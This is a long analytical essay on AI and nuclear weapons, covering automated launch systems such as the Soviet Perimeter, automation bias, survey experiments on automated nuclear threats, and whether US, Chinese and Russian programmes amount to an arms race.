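A large network of small satellites makes jamming more attractive, and perhaps also weapons that damage many satellites at once. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Russia is developing a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable the satellites of countries not involved in the war.

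### Perimeter and retaliation without leaders

An attacker who can kill the people who would order a launch does not need to find every launcher. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to counter this threat. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Delegating Destruction*, once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

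In most accounts, rockets carrying radio transmitters would then have passed the order to missile forces. Horowitz notes that specialists disagree about the details and whether the system ever fully entered service. It may still be active in some form. It did not use machine learning, and a person still had to act at the end.

Perimeter could have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch on warning, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether an alarm is real. But the two conditions for handing over authority were not fully independent, since an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could have both set off the sensors and cut the communications.

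Under presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan, the United States also gave commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons themselves in some circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). Delegation protects against the same kind of attack but relies on the commanders' judgement, and a rival cannot easily know how many of them could start a nuclear war.

Automation adds the possibility of hacking. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command and control did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability also launched a nuclear attack.

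The American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to build a dead hand of its own, because faster and stealthier weapons leave leaders less time to respond. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, disagrees in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. Peters would use AI to study how a crisis might escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

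### Fearful states and confident ones

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate after a first strike, the less risk it will take with AI in its nuclear forces. A confident state gains little from a system that reacts faster but might fail, while one that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first minutes of a war may think the system is worth the risk. If he is right, a state that gets better at finding its rival's weapons also gives that rival more reason to automate their launch, which makes both states less safe.

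Horowitz mainly contrasts the United States with Russia. The US Air Force chose not to develop its new B-21 bomber as an uncrewed nuclear aircraft. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation more tempting than the United States does. An uncrewed submarine that stayed at sea for years could give a small nuclear power a more reliable second strike, but it would have no crew to correct a mistake.

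Perimeter fits this pattern because the Soviet Union built it as a precaution against an American strike that could kill its leadership. Horowitz uses it to illustrate the risks of machine decisions, not to test his thesis. The American record complicates the comparison, because the United States also automated part of the process. Once a person activated its emergency message system, the system delivered the launch order to commanders in the field.

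A less famous Soviet program, VRYAN, shows how fear can make a machine less reliable. It was supposed to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but Soviet officials mostly gave it data that confirmed their suspicions. Schwartz and Horowitz write that this bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The officials may have treated the program's output as independent evidence, even though it partly reflected their own opinions.

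Fear is hard to separate from other reasons to automate. Horowitz thinks autocrats may favour automation because they do not trust their soldiers to obey, and both Russia and North Korea are autocracies. Russia also relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. China might be a better test. Its growing arsenal should make it more confident and so less willing to automate, while its political system could make it more willing.

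Militaries have only begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems, so Horowitz thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on strategic stability. His thesis is a prediction, and a few decisions about bombers and drones are not enough to confirm it.

### Too much trust and too little

Horowitz also expects the danger to change as people get used to the technology. At first, they overestimate what it can do, which leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. He cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

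Better software can therefore lead to more mistakes. Suppose an old warning system raises ten false alarms in a decade and suspicious officers catch 95 per cent of them. On average, half a false alarm per decade gets past them. A new system raises only two, but officers trust it so much that they catch only one. One false alarm per decade now gets through, twice as many as before.

In the second period, accidents and disappointment have made people too distrustful. Horowitz compares them to Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading and repeating ones. A warning officer who distrusts a good program might ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. But Horowitz thinks a little undue distrust may be useful in detecting missile attacks, because it protects against automation bias.

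With experience, people's trust in a technology should eventually match its performance. Horowitz doesn't claim that every technology goes through these periods in order, and different people in the same military may be in different ones. Learning how far to trust a nuclear warning system may also be especially hard, since operators get plenty of practice on days without an attack but none with a real one.

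### AI that reaches nuclear decisions indirectly

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published in June, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 article on the risks and benefits of AI in the nuclear chain of command. They found that, for now, the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers. They also saw modest progress towards agreement on human control, including China's public commitment to it in 2024.

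Their assessment is reassuring about launch decisions but less so about the information behind them. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them. An AI tool's error in conventional intelligence could therefore reach people making nuclear decisions even if no nuclear system used AI.

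In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in a CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when the military discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to CNN's account as relayed in the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

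CNN relied on anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The incident had nothing to do with missile warning, and it is far from certain that boarding the ship would have led to war. But it is a clear case of automation bias, because the report led to an operation before anyone caught the mistake. The planners had time to check the report, whereas under launch on warning they might have had only minutes.

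### Do automated threats work better?

A state might automate a launch to coerce others as well as out of fear. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an aggressor could use a system like Perimeter to keep other countries from helping its victim. Threats against a nuclear-armed state are usually hard to make convincing, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. A computer programmed to fire would do so regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the window, so he can no longer swerve.

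An experiment tested the idea with British volunteers and members of parliament. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Everyone first read a vague warning, then one in which Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the explicit threat, the decision to launch remained with Putin. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the forbidden attack. The members of parliament read both versions, in random order.

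The first experiment, in 2023, had 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. The average estimate of that chance was about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when it left the decision to Putin. Automation also raised the share who strongly opposed defying him from 11 to 20 per cent.

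Some of this may have come from a sentence stating outright that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. Automated threats were still more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament. The table gives their average answers, as reported in *Out of the Loop*, the 2025 draft of the study.

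| Question | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by accident | no figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians found the automated threat no more believable than the other nuclear threat; the differences in the first and last rows are small enough to be chance. Yet the politicians were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the other one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

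The August article reports that automated threats were more credible but omits that this held only for the public. The evidence about the people closest to such a decision is one modest effect in a survey where wrong answers had no consequences. It suggests automation might give an aggressor some advantage, but hardly enough to justify risking an accidental launch.

Explicit nuclear threats also had a drawback for Russia. In the public experiments, they made people more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly increase these effects in the first experiment, so a state already making such threats might see little extra political downside in automating them.

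The respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real aggressor would also have to convince its target of this, and the target might suspect that the machine did not exist or that someone in Moscow could still switch it off.

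## Are the United States, China and Russia reacting to one another?

By the Pentagon's count, China's stock of nuclear warheads has tripled since 2020, and in 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for its largest budget ever. Each build-up may be a response to the other, but rivals can also arm at the same time for separate reasons or because the same outside change affects both.

### What would count as a reaction?

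A weapon built in reaction to a rival's move must appear after that move, with enough time in between to design and build it. Timing is therefore more useful for ruling out a cause than for confirming one. But governments sometimes respond to weapons they only expect a rival to build, so a programme that starts before the rival's may still be a reaction to the expected weapon.

Officials' stated reasons for investing in military AI are useful evidence but not very reliable. A foreign threat is a good argument for funding, so a military may cite a rival to justify a program it wanted anyway. A government that is arming for prestige is unlikely to admit it.

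The best evidence that a state is reacting to a rival is usually a programme that exploits a particular weakness in the rival's forces, or repairs a weakness in its own that the rival could exploit. If China mainly feared that American software would find its launchers, it would buy decoys and extra launchers, and move its launchers out of their garrisons more often. If it mainly feared American interceptors, it would put more warheads and decoys on each missile. If it mainly wanted status, it would aim for an arsenal close in size to America's, even if that arsenal were vulnerable.

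Imitation is easy to mistake for reaction. A military that wants to catch up with a stronger one tends to buy the same things, while one that feels threatened often buys something different, such as air defences to counter bombers.

### What the United States is buying

In 2018 Reuters reported that the US military was spending more on secret AI research to help predict missile launches and to track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The article, which The Japan Times carried, relied on more than half a dozen anonymous sources, including officials who described several classified programmes.

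The timing of the American hunt for mobile launchers fits a response to North Korea better than one to China. North Korea first tested missiles that could reach the US mainland in 2017, by which time China had carried such missiles on vehicles for about ten years. American interest in the problem is older still. The Congressional Budget Office studied radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers in 2007, 13 years before China began its new silo fields, so the hunt cannot have started as a response to China's recent build-up. But it does fit a weakness of America's rivals, since North Korea, China and Russia all rely on mobile launchers and the United States has none that others could find by copying its methods.

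Outsiders do not know whether the classified programmes grew, ended or became part of something larger. More is public about the US Space Force's work on radar satellites that track moving vehicles. The satellites are partly meant to replace the E-8 JSTARS, a radar aircraft that the US Air Force used to track ground forces and retired in 2023. The United States would want a replacement whether or not China built more missiles, but Chinese planners have to allow for the satellites being used against their missile launchers.

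Spending on autonomy has risen much more visibly. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 financial year, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all the department's work on uncrewed systems, including maintenance and training, so some of the roughly 240-fold increase comes from moving existing spending under a new heading.

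The Pentagon may also not get the money. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that most of the group's funding depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the whole $1.5 trillion defence request depends on the same procedure.

The group replaces Replicator, a drone programme that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced in 2023 as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the Pentagon's own account, Replicator was a reaction to China, although officials had also been watching drones transform the war in Ukraine. However, it was a reaction to China's conventional forces. Thousands of cheap drones would be useful in a war over Taiwan, but most could not reach a launcher in central China.

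The clearest American response to China's nuclear build-up concerns the size of the American arsenal, not AI. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American concern that an arsenal sized for Russia might be too small now that China was building so many weapons.

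### What Chinese researchers fear

Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of the New York Times, read more than 100 recent studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers for a review the paper published on 23 November 2026. Stanciuc quotes two of these researchers, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who warned that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

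Even a decision that fast would not make moving launchers easy to hit. It would save about half an hour, as faster image recognition might, but an attacker would still need more than 70 warheads for each launcher on open ground. The saving would matter more if satellites had seen crews preparing to leave their garrison, because an attack that took half an hour instead of an hour might arrive before they left.

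Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, cautions that Buckley's article reports fears and forecasts, with no proof that AI can already locate China's missiles and no official statement from Beijing. It also quotes Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group. Reiner said nobody was handing the launch decision to AI, but AI would now shape all the information a leader would use to decide whether to fire.

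Some of the studies point to a fear of interceptors rather than of detection. According to Noude, they examine how AI could help hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles get past an enemy's defences. This would not protect a launcher that American satellites had found.

Chinese specialists also disagree with one another. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites a March 2025 paper from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies arguing that American use of AI in nuclear command would lead China to make its missiles more mobile and better at penetrating defences. A Chinese article from 2020 rated the threat much lower. It argued that drones with conventional explosives could not destroy hardened silos and would struggle to hunt launchers in mountain caves or submarines in a vast ocean.

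Even a large number of worried papers is weak evidence of what leaders think. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* criticised an earlier New York Times story that had used dozens of Chinese military studies to suggest a major shift in China's nuclear doctrine. The Union's analysts examined the Chinese texts and found little evidence of such a shift. The 2026 review makes a more modest claim than that story did. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes much the same fear as the review, that American AI surveillance could expose China's nuclear forces on land and at sea. This fear is evidently common among Chinese specialists, but it is unknown how far Xi Jinping shares it.

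### Do China's warheads and silos answer that fear?

The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and just over 600 in 2024. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, now estimate about 620, but they can match the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

Korda (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon saw China's warhead production slow in 2024 but still expects the country to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 from 620, China would have to add about 95 a year, close to its pace from 2020 to 2024.

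China began building three silo fields in its northern deserts in March 2020. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90. The silos are about three kilometres apart so that one warhead cannot destroy two. All three fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The locations would make sense if China feared that the United States might disarm it without using nuclear weapons.

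China's silos make more sense as a precaution against concealment failing than as a form of concealment, since anyone can buy satellite pictures of them. An attacker that used two warheads on each of the 320 silos, whether or not it held a missile, would need 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), the table that accompanies the estimate of 620 warheads, lists only about 150 for the missiles meant for these silos.

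China is also building an early-warning system, which could let it launch on warning. Korda reports the Pentagon's assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves about 26 minutes for radar to confirm the attack and leaders to decide how to respond. The United States and Russia have had similar systems for decades, so China may simply be copying them.

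Timing is the main problem with AI as an explanation. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and Reuters reported on the launcher-hunting research in 2018. China broke ground on the silos less than two years later, and engineers must have chosen the sites and designed the silos before that. If Wu's estimates are right, Chinese leaders had also doubted their ability to retaliate since at least the 1980s, so AI may have worsened those doubts but cannot have created them.

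China's peacetime habits also suggest that its leaders don't expect a sudden disarming strike. Kristensen and colleagues think the military stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. A government that expected AI to expose its missiles at any moment would have good reason to keep more of them armed and on the road. China may be holding back because Xi distrusts his officers. He has removed many senior ones, including the top two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles.

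Satellite pictures can mislead analysts about a state's motives. In April and May 2024, camouflage structures went up over more than 30 silos at Yumen. Kristensen and colleagues think workers were probably repairing faulty lids, although the structures looked like an attempt at concealment. American intelligence had earlier reported that corruption had left some silos unable to launch properly.

### Overestimating a rival

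Chinese specialists have been wrong about American military AI before. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied 58 journal articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. The writers tended to describe American military AI as better than public sources supported, and some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending.

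CSET compared these fears with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway.

Small errors in estimating a rival's progress can become large when a state plans years ahead. Suppose a rival's detection improves by 10 per cent a year, but a cautious planner assumes 20 per cent. After ten years, detection is 2.6 times as good as at the start, but the planner has prepared for it to be 6.2 times as good. The planner has therefore bought enough missiles to withstand more than twice the real threat, and the rival may respond to the extra ones.

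Such errors can also be convenient for people seeking funding. CSET found that Chinese experts often used the gap with the United States to argue for faster investment in military AI. An engineer who wants a bigger laboratory has little reason to check whether an American system works as advertised. Researchers would also find it hard to publish doubts about such claims if senior officers had already based their plans on them.

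The United States has made similar mistakes about China. Kristensen and colleagues recall that in 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency forecast more than 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. The Pentagon then erred in the other direction. In 2020 it expected the stockpile to at least double within ten years, but by its later estimates the doubling took about two. Analysts who remember that underestimate may now prefer to guess high.

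### Other explanations

Chinese officials have given few detailed reasons for the build-up, and CSIS's *China’s Expanding Nuclear Capabilities* notes that no official announcement has explained it. Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026) reports that a government white paper of November 2025 described improvements in early warning, survivability and the ability of missiles to penetrate defences. These improvements are all consistent with a reaction to American forces, but the white paper did not explain why China needed so many silos.

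Logan and Saunders (2023), in *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, tested six possible explanations. For each, they predicted what forces and policies China would have if that explanation were true, then compared the predictions with what China was building.

| Explanation | What China would want | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Secure second strike | Enough surviving weapons to retaliate as American forces improve | Strong |
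| Nuclear shield | Freedom to act, especially over Taiwan, without American intervention | Strong |
| Great-power status | A force more like those of the United States and Russia | Strong |
| Bureaucratic politics | Whatever the services, leaders and weapons makers bargain for | Weak |
| Theatre deterrence | Weapons for limited nuclear strikes in the region | Least |
| Nuclear superiority | More and better weapons than other nuclear states | Least |

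Strictly, only the first explanation describes a reaction to American programmes. A nuclear shield would be aimed at the United States but would be worth having even if American weapons stopped improving. If China is seeking status, it would measure its arsenal against the American one and might copy an improvement that did not threaten it. Counting silos cannot distinguish these motives because all three are reasons to build more missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program* likewise finds that visible changes do not clearly show what arsenal China wants, or why.

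Missile defence is probably the strongest rival to AI as a cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes experts as divided over whether China is responding to threats such as American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, or pursuing a more aggressive agenda. The United States has had interceptors against long-range missiles since 2004, and China's older DF-5B missile can carry up to five warheads, which is a sensible way to overwhelm them. The Golden Dome missile shield, which Donald Trump announced in January 2025, came too late to explain the silos. China's fear of interceptors is hard to separate from its fear of detection, because a shield that could not stop 300 missiles might stop the 20 that survived a first strike.

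Domestic politics affects both China and the United States. A larger arsenal may also bring Xi prestige at home. American missile defence is a presidential project, and any funding that passes through budget reconciliation depends on the majority party's unity as well as on what China does.

China may now be able to afford more nuclear forces. Mark Cozad, an American defence analyst, told The Cipher Brief that Beijing had long held back because an arms race might have damaged its economy. He said it might now think its conventional forces are good enough that it can spare money for nuclear ones. Another analyst, Andrew Scobell, pointed out that China also has to think about its nuclear-armed neighbours Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

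**Military bureaucracies** can make a build-up larger than its original purpose required. A RAND brief on China's strategic missiles noted a lack of organisational barriers between conventional and nuclear programmes, so an advance in a conventional missile could create pressure for a nuclear version even if no leader had asked for one. Logan and Saunders found only weak support for bureaucratic bargaining as the cause of the whole build-up, but it may still explain some of the details. The faulty silo lids, for example, suggest that procurement officers had interests of their own.

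**Commercial technology** gives the United States and China military AI that neither had to develop for a particular threat. Yuan describes Chinese military robot dogs that run on a model from the company DeepSeek, and Saalman notes that American nuclear weapons laboratories use models from OpenAI. Each military would probably have adopted such models soon after they appeared, whatever the other was doing.

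General modernisation explains most of China's military AI better than nuclear fear does. In 2020 Xi set out three steps for the armed forces: mechanisation, then "informatisation" (digital networks), then "intelligentisation" (AI). The aim is a world-class military by the middle of the century. This is partly competitive, since the United States sets the standard, but a target 30 years away depends little on any one American programme.

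*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 100 articles on AI published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals linked to the Chinese military. Most were about speeding up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, or moving supplies. Their writers worried about scarce data and officers who did not understand AI, but paid little attention to the danger of escalation.

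Buckley also read more than 100 Chinese papers but came away with a very different impression, most likely because he was looking for work on nuclear weapons, while Wang and colleagues were looking at military AI in general. Both can be right, because the fear that AI will expose nuclear missiles is a serious subject for nuclear specialists but a small part of what the Chinese military writes about AI.

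### Russia and India

Russia has reacted more plainly to American missile defence than to American AI. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and said they were a response to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. Poseidon fits that explanation well, because it travels underwater and so avoids interceptors in space. Horowitz argues that Russia's worries about its second-strike capability may also make it more willing to automate, but there is much less public evidence about how Russia views American detection software.

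A neighbour's build-up does not always cause alarm. China shares a long border with Russia and is adding warheads faster than any other state, but Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that one part of Russia likes the build-up because it helps Russia stand up to the United States. Richardson's equations have no term for a rival's weapons being useful to a third country.

India offers even less evidence of a nuclear AI race. Saalman finds that its official statements on military AI mostly concern border incursions, terrorism, smuggling, natural disasters and conventional warfare. India uses AI in manufacturing some of its nuclear-capable missiles, but this is closer to modernising factories than to competing with China or Pakistan over hidden launchers.

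### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the term "arms race" is wrong for military AI. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, he said that spending on it is too low to meet the scholarly definition. A couple of years earlier, Bloomberg had put AI at about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. Scharre said spending at that level meant AI was "not even a priority", whatever senior officials claimed.

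He called the contest an "adoption competition" instead. He estimates that leading American AI laboratories are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the US military is 5 to 10 years behind the best available AI. A one-year lead in the laboratory gives little advantage to a military that takes five years to use it. If he is right, the military that reorganises fastest will win. His estimate may also help explain why Chinese experts overrate American military AI, since they can read about the newest commercial models much more easily than they can see what American soldiers use.

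The 2027 budget request only slightly weakens Scharre's argument about money. The $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare is about 3.6 per cent of the total, and it would pay for airframes, fuel and training as well as AI. It is also a request for future spending, whereas Bloomberg estimated what the Pentagon already spent.

A larger weakness is that a budget share is a poor guide to how a rival will respond. Software that cost a few hundred million dollars would be a tiny part of the US defence budget, but if it threatened Chinese launchers, China might respond by adding a hundred missiles. Most of the cost of an AI contest could then be in the rival's nuclear budget.

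China's government also rejects the label. It says it "does not engage in any nuclear arms race" and keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires. Kristensen and colleagues point out that it has never defined the minimum or an arms race. China has tripled its stockpile in a few years, which goes well beyond normal modernisation, and fear of American forces is probably one reason, so its buildup meets most of the definition. American modernisation does not yet, because it has replaced old weapons without enlarging the stockpile. That could change now that New START no longer limits how many warheads the United States deploys.

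### Which programmes fit the pattern?

The table applies the three tests to the main programmes. The last column is a judgement, and classified documents could change several entries.

| Programme | Timing | Stated reason | Fit with the rival's forces | A reaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research on finding mobile launchers | Soon after North Korea's 2017 tests, before China's build-up | Warning of a nuclear launch | Strong | Yes, mainly to North Korea |
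| US radar satellites for moving targets | Follows the loss of older aircraft | Conventional war | Partial | Mostly replacement |
| US drones and autonomy | After China's conventional build-up and the war in Ukraine | China's larger numbers | Strong for Taiwan, weak for nuclear forces | Partly |
| US reluctance to extend New START | After China's silos | China's build-up and Russia's war | Strong | Yes |
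| Chinese warheads and silos | Too early for AI to be the main cause | Little beyond national security | Strong against a disarming strike | Largely, but to American strike forces and interceptors in general |
| Chinese AI for kill chains and supply | Follows national plans and commercial AI | A world-class military | Weak | Mostly imitation and modernisation |
| Chinese counter-AI | After American militaries began using AI for targeting | Defeating an enemy's AI | Strong | Yes |
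| Russia's Poseidon | After the US left the treaty in 2002 | American missile defence | Strong | Yes, but not to AI |
| Indian military AI | No clear link to a rival's programme | Borders and conventional war | Weak | Little sign of it |

China's preparations to deceive an enemy's AI are the best example of a reaction to AI itself, since they would be pointless if other militaries did not use it. They also cost much less than missiles. The most expensive programmes in the table have older causes, and would probably exist in some form even if nobody had invented image recognition.

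AI could have more influence on China's next decisions than it had on the decision to build the silos. If the estimate of 150 warheads is right, more than half of the 320 silos may still have none, and Chinese leaders have to decide how many to fill. They will do so after several years of warnings from their own researchers that American software is learning to find China's road-mobile launchers.

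## Should states hold back from nuclear-related AI?

China's leaders must decide how many of their new silos to fill without knowing how good American detection software will become. The United States could make that choice less pressing by promising not to use AI to find Chinese missiles, and China could offer something in return. Whether such promises are wise depends on what each side would give up, which might be AI that decides when to fire nuclear weapons, AI that finds a rival's nuclear forces, or AI that protects the state's own forces.

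### Deciding, hunting and protecting

A confident state loses almost nothing by giving up automated launch, even if its rival refuses to do the same. If Russia let a computer fire its missiles, the United States would not become safer by copying it, because there would then be two machines that might make a mistake.

A state that fears for its leaders may see this differently. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that only the president can order an American nuclear launch, as far as the public knows, so an assassination might delay retaliation. A frightened government could authorize more people to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires unless someone regularly sends a coded signal. Suppose the signal is due once a day and fails one time in 10,000. If a single failure launches the missiles, the chance of an accidental nuclear war is about 3.6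 per cent in a year and 31 per cent in ten years.

A promise to keep a person in charge of launches is therefore worth having, though the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls human control necessary but insufficient, partly because the person may be under pressure and choosing from options that a program drew up. The paper also proposes "firebreaks", automatic stops in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use.

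The case for restraint is weakest for AI that protects a state's own nuclear forces. Software that plans decoys or finds gaps in the state's camouflage makes it harder for a rival to strike first, and giving it up might tempt the rival to try. Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that governments should check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, however fast they expect the technology to improve.

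AI that protects a state's own nuclear weapons still carries some risk. A detector built to test a state's own camouflage netting can be developed into a system for finding another state's launchers, and a government that is sure its nuclear arsenal is safe may be bolder in a conventional war. But the security dilemma is most severe for AI that finds weapons, because any improvement in one state's ability to find them makes its rival's weapons harder to hide.

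### The case for restraint

The argument against using AI to hunt a rival's nuclear forces has four premises.

1. Better hunting makes the rival less sure that it could retaliate after an attack.
2. The rival responds with countermeasures that are expensive and sometimes dangerous.
3. The countermeasures work well enough that the hunter never becomes confident of a disarming strike.
4. In a crisis, both governments have less time to decide, because the rival fears losing its weapons if it waits and the hunter knows this.

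Therefore both states would be safer if neither hunted the other's weapons.

On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy gave two examples of how countermeasures can be dangerous. Launchers drive faster to avoid being hit, which makes road accidents more likely, and crews use their radios less to avoid interception.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent even superintelligent AI from finding a rival's nuclear forces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified.

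A sceptic can object that the premises conflict, because a rival whose arsenal is kept safe by decoys and extra launchers has no reason to fire early. The best answer is that the two governments need different levels of certainty. Suppose a first strike has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the rival's whole arsenal. The attacker would face an 80 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, which should be enough to stop it. But the rival would face a 20 per cent chance of losing its whole deterrent and might well put its missiles on a hair trigger.

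Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that both states should hold back together, not that either should do so alone.

### Why a state might refuse

The most obvious reason for a state not to hold back is that its rival may carry on regardless. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, quotes Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, as saying that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions. If the Soviet Union was aggressive, the weapons would be needed, and if it was not, the United States would only have wasted some money. Perle's reasoning leaves out the possibility that the build-up would frighten a peaceful rival into becoming dangerous.

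How much a state risks by trusting its rival also depends on its margin of safety, as Jervis argued in 1978. The United States could probably tolerate some Chinese cheating on detection for years because it has missile submarines. North Korea has none in service and might not survive trusting a rival by mistake even once.

Another objection is that states cannot easily observe each other's software. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. This makes cheating easy and honest restraint less useful. If China cannot tell whether the United States has trained a program to find its launchers, an American government could give up the program and do little to reassure China.

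States tend to overlook a rival's cooperation even when it is visible. Jervis recalls that American officials drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's agreement to the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, or from its withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War. Rivals would be even less likely to notice a decision not to build a detector. The best response is to forgo systems that a rival can observe, such as large networks of radar satellites or missiles that can change target in flight, since a detector is much less threatening without them.

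Those satellites also serve conventional war and warning, however, so a state could not easily give them up. General-purpose AI makes restraint harder still, because it may not be clear which program a state is supposed to give up. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that general AI systems could do military intelligence work themselves or speed up research on more specialised military AI.

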